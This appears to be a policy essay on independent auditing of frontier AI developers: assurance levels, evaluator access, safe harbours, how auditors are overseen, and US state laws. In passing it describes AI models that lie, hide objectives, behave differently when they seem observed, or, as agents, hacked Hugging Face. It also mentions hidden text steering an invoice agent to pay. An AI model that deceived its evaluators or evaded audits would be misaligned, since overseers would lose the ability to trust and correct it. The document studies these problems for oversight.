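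When Goyal and colleagues tested detectors for lies by language models, access to one hidden layer (a stage of computation inside the model) brought most of the benefit of seeing inside. Across four models, detectors with 3,000 conversations scored 0.90 on average without hidden layers and 0.98 with one. Detectors with one layer and only 100 conversations scored 0.92. Further layers added almost nothing. But the best-equipped detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. An evaluator who has full access and finds no lies may therefore have looked for the wrong kind.

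The first two experiments used small classifiers rather than language models, and none of the three was a security test. Access to internals may also be more useful when evaluators don't know what they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. The game doesn't show whether the successful team needed both the weights and the training data.

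### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information isn't enough to justify trust in a developer's security, because some details have to stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. The public also has little reason to take the developer's word. They conclude that independent experts should see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. They also propose a way to tell outsiders how much an evaluator saw.

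They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of developers' systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most outside testing doesn't meet that condition. For example, a researcher who sends 500 forged bills to a product on sale is assessing it without the access an audit requires.

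Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead about the rest. A developer may sell a well-behaved model while its staff use a riskier one, or loosen a filter the week after the audit. It may protect customer logins carefully but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed.

Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

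| Level | Time | Main access | Example of a permitted conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; visible reasoning; a few internal documents | In three weeks, we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Skills that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
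| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; decision and incident records; interviews across departments | We reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules this time | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; full computing accounts; authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above the agreed size | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion among several parties |
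| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. Both can catch carelessness, but a company determined to deceive them would probably succeed. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. One use they imagine for AAL-4 is verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

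Every conclusion would hold only under stated conditions. For example, a finding about the model behind the invoices agent would lapse if the developer replaced that model.

The levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief check as a thorough one, but a single number can't show where an evaluator's access was deep and where it was shallow. After the Hugging Face incident, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They got further inside the company than most evaluators do, but Goyal and colleagues report that they had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical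 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers need to know about limits like these whether they are reading an incident investigation, as here, or an audit. Brundage and colleagues would have every audit report list what the auditor did not examine, and why.

Since then, the largest developers have promised evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Soon after the companies made their promises, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) pointed out that even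 employee-level access does not guarantee a useful report.

### Researchers without an invitation

All four levels require the developer's cooperation. Many researchers instead test public products without asking, and a developer may mistake them for attackers. For example, a researcher who sends forged bills to the invoices agent to test it looks much like a criminal to the seller.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits over good-faith work in the public interest, if they followed established rules for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop the developer from closing their accounts for such work. The most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw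 the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. Meta and Anthropic were the only judges under their policies at the time.

In 2026, Brundage and colleagues extended the proposal to professional auditors, who might otherwise turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits they couldn't afford. They also warned that if a law shielded both developers and auditors too broadly, nobody might be liable when an audited system caused harm. They would protect only people who could show, if challenged, that they had disclosed flaws responsibly and had not misused sensitive information. Developers could promise this protection on their websites without waiting for a law.

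A few evaluators now have far better access than anyone had in 2024, but they got it by invitation. Uninvited researchers seem to be in much the same position as before, since Brundage and colleagues still say that fear of suspended accounts and legal reprisals deters researchers.

### Who can run the tests

Even researchers who have permission may not be able to run a test themselves. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, study who controls the computing power, test data, scoring software, funding and models that an evaluation needs. Their PAAI framework covers power (who decides what to test and who owns the resources), access (on what terms others can use them), adequacy (whether they are good enough for the purpose) and independence (whether evaluators can choose, run, publish and repeat their tests without anyone's approval).

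Adan and colleagues selected 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers classified each project separately, then settled their disagreements. To check whether the pattern was specific to Africa, the team also examined the roles of ten government institutes in three international joint tests, which gave 29 records.

African teams that designed an evaluation but did not control its resources achieved at most partial independence. IrokoBench, a set of language tests, depended on five short-term sources of computing credits, each requiring a separate application. Only two of the 12 projects rated high for independence, Sunbird AI's in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, and both controlled their resources for as long as the project lasted. None of the 12 documented access to a proprietary model's internals or to a model before its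 release, so their results came too late to affect release decisions.

The joint tests are closer to the case of the invoices agent. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But there is no record that it ran a model, and the tasks were scored with a lead institute's tools. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If an agent in Nairobi received a forged bill in Kiswahili, an unreliable scorer might record a failure as a pass. The Kenyan researchers would be best placed to notice the error, but they would have had no control over the scorer.

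Lack of money doesn't fully explain this, because Canada has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises either. It is unclear from the records whether Canada or Kenya chose its role. Adan and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Most of the African projects were about language or medicine, not security.

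They conclude that access without control can leave evaluators dependent, that short projects are a poor way to fund continuing oversight, and that deciding what counts as harm is a question of authority as well as method. They want every participant in a joint test to run models directly, lead at least one part and have the right to publish. This seems a modest request for an exercise meant to share expertise, and running the models wouldn't always take much hardware. One of Sunbird's studies used about 20 hours of GPU time.

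### The developer's objections

Developers' most serious reason for limiting access is that the weights could be stolen. The usual reply is that evaluators seldom need a copy. They can query the model and examine some of its internals through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work on the developer's premises. This greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Charnock and colleagues note that someone can infer parts of a model's architecture from the word probabilities it returns.

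Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret too. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a collaboration that included Google and Singapore's AI safety institute, addressed both problems with a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts data in the computer's memory. The team ran part of a private benchmark on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, without Google seeing the prompts or the evaluators seeing the weights. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run a benchmark without trusting each other with their secrets, but weaker evidence that the approach would work for deeper audits, which involve much more than sending prompts. Charnock and colleagues expect such tools will have to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

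Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators remember what they have read. A firm that works for several developers might unintentionally pass on a useful training method. A partial solution is to use a "clean team", as companies do in mergers. Its members see confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Developers can also screen staff, issue monitored laptops and give each evaluator only the files needed for one task. These measures work well for checking who can copy the weights, but less well for reviewing training records, where the evaluator may need to see exactly what a competitor would most like to know.

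Screening may also exclude evaluators because of their nationality. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. If only cleared citizens of the developer's country could do the deepest work, Kenya's institute would be even less able to run its own tests.

A third worry is that the findings could be dangerous. Delaying publication deals with this when the developer can fix the fault. If the testing firm finds hidden text that makes the invoices agent pay anyone, it can give the seller time to fix the fault and then publish. As with redactions, the delay needs a deadline. Waiting doesn't help with a method that will stay dangerous, such as a way to make a pathogen more harmful. The evaluator can then publish the conclusion and leave out the method, much as the US government could keep its benchmark tasks secret and still publish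 its criteria.

Developers also want a say in what becomes public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Two days later Anthropic said that METR would publish its results, but that some information had to stay confidential because it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

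Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. METR did something similar in its report on Hugging Face, which states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. That statement is valuable because it comes from the investigators rather than OpenAI. Readers still have to trust the investigators, so confidentiality makes it more important who chooses and pays them.

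The last objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A frontier developer can afford this. Staff time and delay are probably a greater burden. Staff have to prepare files and answer questions, and a model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators test the wrong version. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact would save time, but thorough testing will still sometimes delay a release.

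A secure room doesn't help if the developer refuses to be evaluated. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company, a practice they borrow from financial auditing. For instance, if the seller of the invoices agent wouldn't hand over its payment logs, the auditor would decline to confirm that managers approve every large payment, and would tell customers why.

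## Who oversees the auditors

Each of the six companies that signed the White House accord has agreed to hire an outside auditor, but nobody has said who is qualified to be one. A company could keep its promise by hiring METR, a large accounting firm or a new consultancy. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted the day after the signing that the accord names no auditors.

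Audit firms have complained about this gap. Desai, the head of Schellman, wants minimum qualifications for assessors and independent reviews of their work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms sell assessments, so a rule allowing only qualified firms to audit AI developers would probably bring them business and keep out some competitors.

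Writers in the accounting press may hope for the same work. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that a new Illinois law requires an audit by "a profession that does not exist". Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, thinks the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, lacks truly independent verification. But journalists who don't sell audits have found the same problem. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

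The invoices agent illustrates A-LIGN's point about undercutting. Suppose one firm writes 500 new forged bills for the test and charges $60,000, while another sends 50 old ones from a public list and charges $5,000. The seller can put "independently audited" on its website either way. If customers can't tell the difference, the seller has little reason to pay for the better audit, and the careful firm loses the work.

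There are three main proposals for overseeing auditors. An accreditation body could check them against international standards, the government could license them, or the industry could set up a self-regulatory organisation. The proposals differ in who decides which auditors may practise, who pays the overseer, who inspects the auditors' work, and what happens to an auditor whose work is poor.

### Accreditation

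Suppose the company selling the invoices agent wants a certificate that customers in Germany and Canada will trust. It hires a laboratory to send the forged bills and a certification body to decide whether the results meet a standard. ISO and the IEC have written standards for both kinds of organization. ISO/IEC 17025 describes what a competent testing laboratory does, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard.

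An accreditation body then checks the laboratory against the standard it must meet. Its assessors read the laboratory's procedures, review the testers' training, watch them run a test, and compare the laboratory's results with those of other laboratories. If the laboratory passes, the body accredits it for particular tests, so an accreditation for electrical cords doesn't cover forged invoices. The assessors return regularly, and the accreditation can be suspended or withdrawn if the work gets worse.

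Accreditation bodies must themselves meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and their counterparts from other countries visit to check that they do. Bodies that pass recognise one another's accreditations, so a German customer has some reason to trust a laboratory that a Canadian body has accredited.

The seller of the agent pays the laboratory and the certification body, which in turn pay the accreditation body, so each checker depends on fees from the firms it checks. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which may not seek a profit, so a weak certifier will find it hard to switch to a more lenient one. The United States has several private accreditation bodies, which gives American firms more choice. Neither system stops the seller from looking for the most lenient accredited certifier.

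An accreditation body can withdraw a laboratory's accreditation, but it can't fine anyone. Losing accreditation could ruin a laboratory whose clients need accredited results, but it would have little effect on one whose clients don't ask for accreditation.

Accreditation matters more under EU product law. Before a manufacturer can sell certain high-risk products, a "notified body" must review the design, test the product and report on whether it meets the rules, as Brundage and colleagues explain. A national authority appoints the notified body, usually after the accreditation body has checked it, and can restrict or withdraw the appointment. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body but remains legally responsible for the product. Public inspectors also spot-check products already on sale and can order recalls or fines, so they may still catch a notified body's mistake. The EU's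 AI Act uses notified bodies for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices, but it lets the makers of most other high-risk systems do their own assessments. An agent that pays bills would not normally need a notified body.

Even the EU's oversight of medical device auditors has failed badly. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while holding a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system but announced its visits, and PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. After the scandal, the European Commission called on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, and inspectors from other countries began to join the checks on notified bodies. An AI developer could deceive its auditors more easily than PIP did, by running a safer model during the week of the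 audit.

Accreditation shows that a laboratory follows its method competently, which is useful only if the method is good. A laboratory could keep its accreditation while sending every agent the same 500 forged bills, long after criminals had moved on to other attacks. For frontier models, even the experts may not have a good method, and an accreditation body can't supply one. Krywko cites research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce that found models behave somewhat differently depending on who appears to be talking to them. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

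### A licence from the government

*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, proposes that the government itself license the auditors of frontier developers. The draft calls these auditors independent verification organisations. The director of CAISI, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, would issue the licences.

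An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would get developers to fix faults, and how it would keep up with new technology. The director would grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts could advise on particular risks.

The director would judge whether a plan ensures "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage or lost property, by means such as help with a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. An invoice agent that paid a few forged bills would cause far less harm than this.

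Under the draft, the government would set the goal and let each verifier propose its own tests. This is a sensible way around slow standards committees, because a verifier could change its tests in weeks. But two licensed verifiers could differ considerably on what is adequate, and the developer would choose between them. The draft requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed verifier within a year of enactment and to be audited every six months after that. It does not require the developer to change verifiers, nor does it let anyone else choose the verifier.

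The requirement that verifiers be independent of the AI industry could be awkward to apply, because a verifier would probably earn most of its money from a few AI companies. The director would have to write conflict-of-interest rules that set a limit on this dependence, and verifiers would have to report where their money comes from.

The draft's provisions for checking the verifiers are better. A senior partner would have to sign each report and certify that it leaves out nothing material. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that such signatures improved financial audits. The verifier would send the report to the director, who could ask for the unredacted version and the supporting material. If something such as a new model capability later invalidated a finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

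The director could also order another audit to "reproduce or validate" the findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But the developer would have to obtain it, and nothing in the section stops the developer from hiring the same verifier or a friendly rival. The director would need to fix this in the regulations, because a back-check is much less convincing if the company being audited chooses who does it.

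The director must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if it didn't follow the plan, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. The director must also revoke the licence if a model that the verifier approved turns out not to have acceptable mitigation. Read literally, this last rule would punish a careful verifier for one honest mistake, but a director with only three or four verifiers to choose from might be very reluctant to revoke a licence.

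Injured people, however, could do little. The draft makes a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it audited, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules would not be liable. If a verifier's lie cost a bank $2 billion but nobody was physically hurt, the bank apparently couldn't sue the verifier. The section also forbids knowing misrepresentation in an audit report but sets no fine for it, whereas a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking its own duties.

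Verifiers arguably need protection, since no small non-profit could insure against a $2 billion claim, and some would refuse the work. But the licence would then be almost the only thing making them careful. The public could add little pressure, because the draft exempts audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

The overseer might also be weak. Application and renewal fees would pay for the licensing, which is better than relying on Congress alone. But the director would have to judge whether a plan for testing biological or cyber risks is good enough, and CAISI has had at most $10 million a year and has had trouble keeping a director. The section would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. With the first audits due after a year, each developer would have four or five audits before the law expired, and an audit firm might hesitate to hire 30 specialists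 for a market that could disappear so soon.

### A FINRA for AI

The third proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) calls for a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, watches the markets for manipulation and licenses people who sell securities. FINRA's members fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

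Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs that an agent deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted this to happen within months, ideally with the body operating before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

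A body of this kind would do much of an auditor's work itself. Hassabis mentions outside auditors only briefly, as helpers with assessments and new benchmarks. He doesn't say who would admit them, who would inspect their work, or what would happen if they did it badly. He wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board but doesn't say who would appoint them, which matters a great deal if the companies are paying.

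Industry funding could pay for skilled staff and large amounts of computing power, which the government has so far not provided. Compulsory membership would also end auditor shopping, because a developer that disliked a result couldn't hire a different auditor. The body would at first consult the developers when writing its tests, but Hassabis wants it to develop enough expertise to write secret tests on its own.

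*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the idea of a FINRA-style body for AI quickly won support from technology executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering such a body, with the SEC as its overseer. The SEC has expertise in brokers but no obvious way to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability is sound.

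FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA didn't apply its new "restricted" label to any firm in the first year it could, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. Bennett's criticism is more worrying, because SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits and a regulator may have good reasons to be slow in using a new power.

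An AI version might depend even more on its members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can displease most of them with little risk. If six frontier developers shared the costs equally, each would provide about 17% of the budget, and any of them could leave during the voluntary stage. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and scientific director of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, criticised the voluntary approach and called for a clear path to mandatory rules. Bengio also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the body's standards. Those auditors could also notice the body's own mistakes.

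By mid-July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favoured some kind of body that would set standards, certify compliance and be able to limit access to dangerous models, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). In September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks about one. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but were now planning their own "Standards Authority for Frontier AI".

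Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A voluntary body without Meta would have no authority over one of the largest developers, and its members might complain about bearing costs that a competitor avoided. Meta did sign the White House accord, which came a day after Stan's report and left each company to hire its own auditor.

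| | Accreditation | Draft Great American AI Act | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits auditors | An accreditation body; in the EU, a national authority appoints notified bodies | The director of CAISI | Left open |
| Who pays the overseer | The firms it accredits | Verifiers, through licence fees | Mostly AI developers |
| Who inspects the auditors' work | The accreditation body's assessors | The director, who can also order repeat audits | Left open; a federal agency would oversee the body itself |
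| Sanction for bad work | Suspension or loss of accreditation | Loss of licence; almost no liability to victims | Left open for auditors; a model that fails could eventually be barred from the US market |

### Enron's auditors

AI auditing lacks the kind of overseer that financial auditing gained only after a scandal. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen was checking work it had helped design, and it could have lost both fees by upsetting its client.

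American accounting firms were supposed to catch such problems by reviewing one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and found its quality controls adequate, in a report that came out weeks after Enron went bankrupt. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk proposed a similar system, in which leading AI companies would test each other's models before release. Deloitte's review of Andersen is a reason to doubt that this would work. Rival developers have the skill to find faults in each other's models and might enjoy doing so. But because its own model would be tested too, each might go easy on the others in the hope that they would do the same.

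In 2002 Congress replaced the audit profession's self-regulation with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints its members. Its funding comes mainly from a levy on listed companies, so the board doesn't have to please the audit firms it inspects. It inspects the largest firms every year and other firms that audit listed companies at least every three years. Inspectors choose audits from the firm's files and check whether the evidence supports the auditor's conclusion. The board can fine a firm, restrict its work or ban it from auditing listed companies. The same law stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

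The client still chooses and pays the auditor, and the PCAOB's inspectors have repeatedly complained about carelessness and box-ticking. It would be more worrying if the inspectors never found anything. Before 2002, the public had to rely on reports like Deloitte's.

Accreditation bodies also inspect laboratories on a schedule, though they depend on the laboratories' fees. The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI's director many of the PCAOB's powers, but the section on verifiers sets no schedule for inspecting them. An official who is short of staff or friendly with the industry could accept the verifiers' reports without checking them. Hassabis's plan, whose overseer would police the developers, would need the most work because it makes no one in particular responsible for policing the auditors.

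Brundage and colleagues propose an AI equivalent of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would be a non-profit that could pay staff more than the government does, and its standards would need government approval. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their credentials. To prevent capture by the industry or a single government, its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members. Some of the co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which the new body would oversee. This makes the proposal more credible, though those evaluators would also be well placed to get the first credentials.

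### Assessors for cloud services

FedRAMP, the federal cloud programme, combines private assessment with public decisions. In the programme's traditional form, a cloud company chooses and pays an assessor, but cannot choose one that helped to prepare the service. An accreditation body has checked the assessor against ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, and the programme's own requirements. The assessor tests the service against security controls from NIST, and a federal agency then reads the report and decides whether to use the service. The programme's staff also review assessors' work and can demand improvements or stop recognising an assessor.

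The cloud company can still look for a lenient assessor, but the report goes to the agency, which is about to put its own data on the service and will suffer if the report is wrong. A careless assessor has a harder time fooling an agency's security staff, who read such reports every month, than fooling its client's marketing department. The invoices company could likewise demand the full audit report before connecting the agent to its bank.

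FedRAMP also depends on the list of controls. An assessor can check whether a cloud service encrypts stored data, and two competent assessors should usually agree. AI auditors can apply this approach directly to questions such as who may copy the model weights, but much less of it applies to whether a model would deceive its users, because nobody has a comparable list for that.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

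The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the overseer delegates too much. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed these employees, although they were meant to represent the FAA. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

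In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who did speak up. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

No serious proposal for AI would let a developer's own employees act as its official auditors. An evaluator from METR who sits in a developer's office still has a different employer and can't lose a promotion for an unwelcome finding. The more relevant danger is that an overseer that delegates nearly all the work may lose the ability to judge it. Brundage and colleagues warn that public or private auditors without enough technical expertise become rubber stamps. CAISI could become a rubber stamp too if it licensed verifiers whose plans it barely understood.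 It would be safer for the centre to keep testing some models itself, both to find dangerous ones and to keep its staff able to recognise a bad audit.

An overseer also needs some power over what happens after an audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that finance and aviation have shown the limits of outside assessment "time and again". She argued that assessors can't change a company's behaviour unless someone makes the company fix the faults they find.

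### A few hundred people

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues made a rough estimate, from public information about the main organisations, that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The total also includes staff at government institutes such as AISI, which a developer can't hire as its auditor. The number may well have grown since, but the White House accord has also increased demand for this work.

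If ten developers each needed a permanent audit team of 15, that would take 150 people, which could be most of the specialists outside government. The teams would also need a wide range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should have every role the developer's team has, because a missing role "can't be audited". This is probably too strict, since a financial auditor doesn't need to know how to run every department of a bank. But a team without a security engineer is unlikely to notice that unauthorized people can copy the model's weights.

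The shortage makes independence rules hard to meet. In other fields, auditors often consider themselves dependent on a client once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each. Many experts also own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for them. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. The government has been stricter with its own overseer. According to Kahn, the administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

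Requiring accreditation straight away could therefore backfire. Suppose 12 firms want to audit frontier developers but only four can do it well. A scheme that mostly checks paperwork might admit three of the eight weaker firms and only two of the four competent ones, because the other two are small research groups without quality manuals. The share of competent firms would rise from a third to 40%, but their number would fall from four to two. Those two could raise their prices, and some developers would have to hire one of the weaker firms.

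The opposite risk is that, without any requirement, weak auditors will take most of the work before anyone knows how to recognise them. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither kind of experience automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. A large, well-known audit firm could easily sell audits its staff don't have the skills to do.

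Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in tiers. A basic credential would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without credentials could still do limited technical work on an audit, so a gifted hacker could contribute without first becoming an expert in audit procedure. They also suggest training academics, who often already have the technical skills.

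How soon accreditation makes sense depends on the kind of audit. Auditors already know how to check access controls and ordinary information security, so buyers can reasonably insist on accredited firms for that work now. Accreditation for testing common business agents could follow fairly soon. Desai mentions a new service from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that insures AI. It combines an established review of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. There are far more accountants than people who can test whether a model could design a computer worm, so accountants could handle the thousands of companies that sell agents like the invoice one.

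For frontier models, an overseer would do better to start by inspecting finished audits than by deciding who may do them. It could require every auditor to register, disclose its clients and keep its evidence, then have another team repeat a random tenth of the work. This would take about a tenth more of the specialists' time, which matters because there are so few of them. But it would catch careless work by a famous firm, and it would give a small research group without a quality manual a chance to show that its work was good.

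## Legal duties to be evaluated and recognition across borders

An overseer can repeat a random tenth of audits only if developers have to hire auditors. No American law required this of frontier developers until Illinois passed one in 2026. California and New York mainly require the same companies to publish their plans. A bill in Congress would go further than Illinois's law and stop states from making similar rules. In the European Union, a developer can still do most of its own testing, but officials can test a model themselves and order the company to withdraw it.

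### Four duties

These laws impose up to four duties on developers. A developer may have to publish a safety framework describing how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. It may have to report serious incidents to the government or submit to an outside evaluation. It may also have to act on what an evaluation finds, for example by fixing a fault or delaying a release.

Suppose a developer states in its framework that it tests every new model for hacking skill. Publishing the framework lets the public know the plan, and an outside evaluator can check whether the developer ran the tests. But the developer can still release a model that is alarmingly good at hacking unless the law also requires it to act on the results.

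| | Publish a framework | Report incidents | Outside evaluation | Act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Within 15 days | No | Only as its own framework says |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | Only as its own framework says |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Within 72 hours | Yearly compliance audit, from 2028 | Only as its own framework says |
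| EU AI Act | Not in the Act; the code of practice asks for one | Without undue delay | Testing required, but the developer may do it; officials may also test | Officials can order fixes, restrictions or withdrawal |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes | Within 72 hours | Yearly compliance audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Emergency orders if a catastrophe is imminent |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three state laws share a template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put most of the duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

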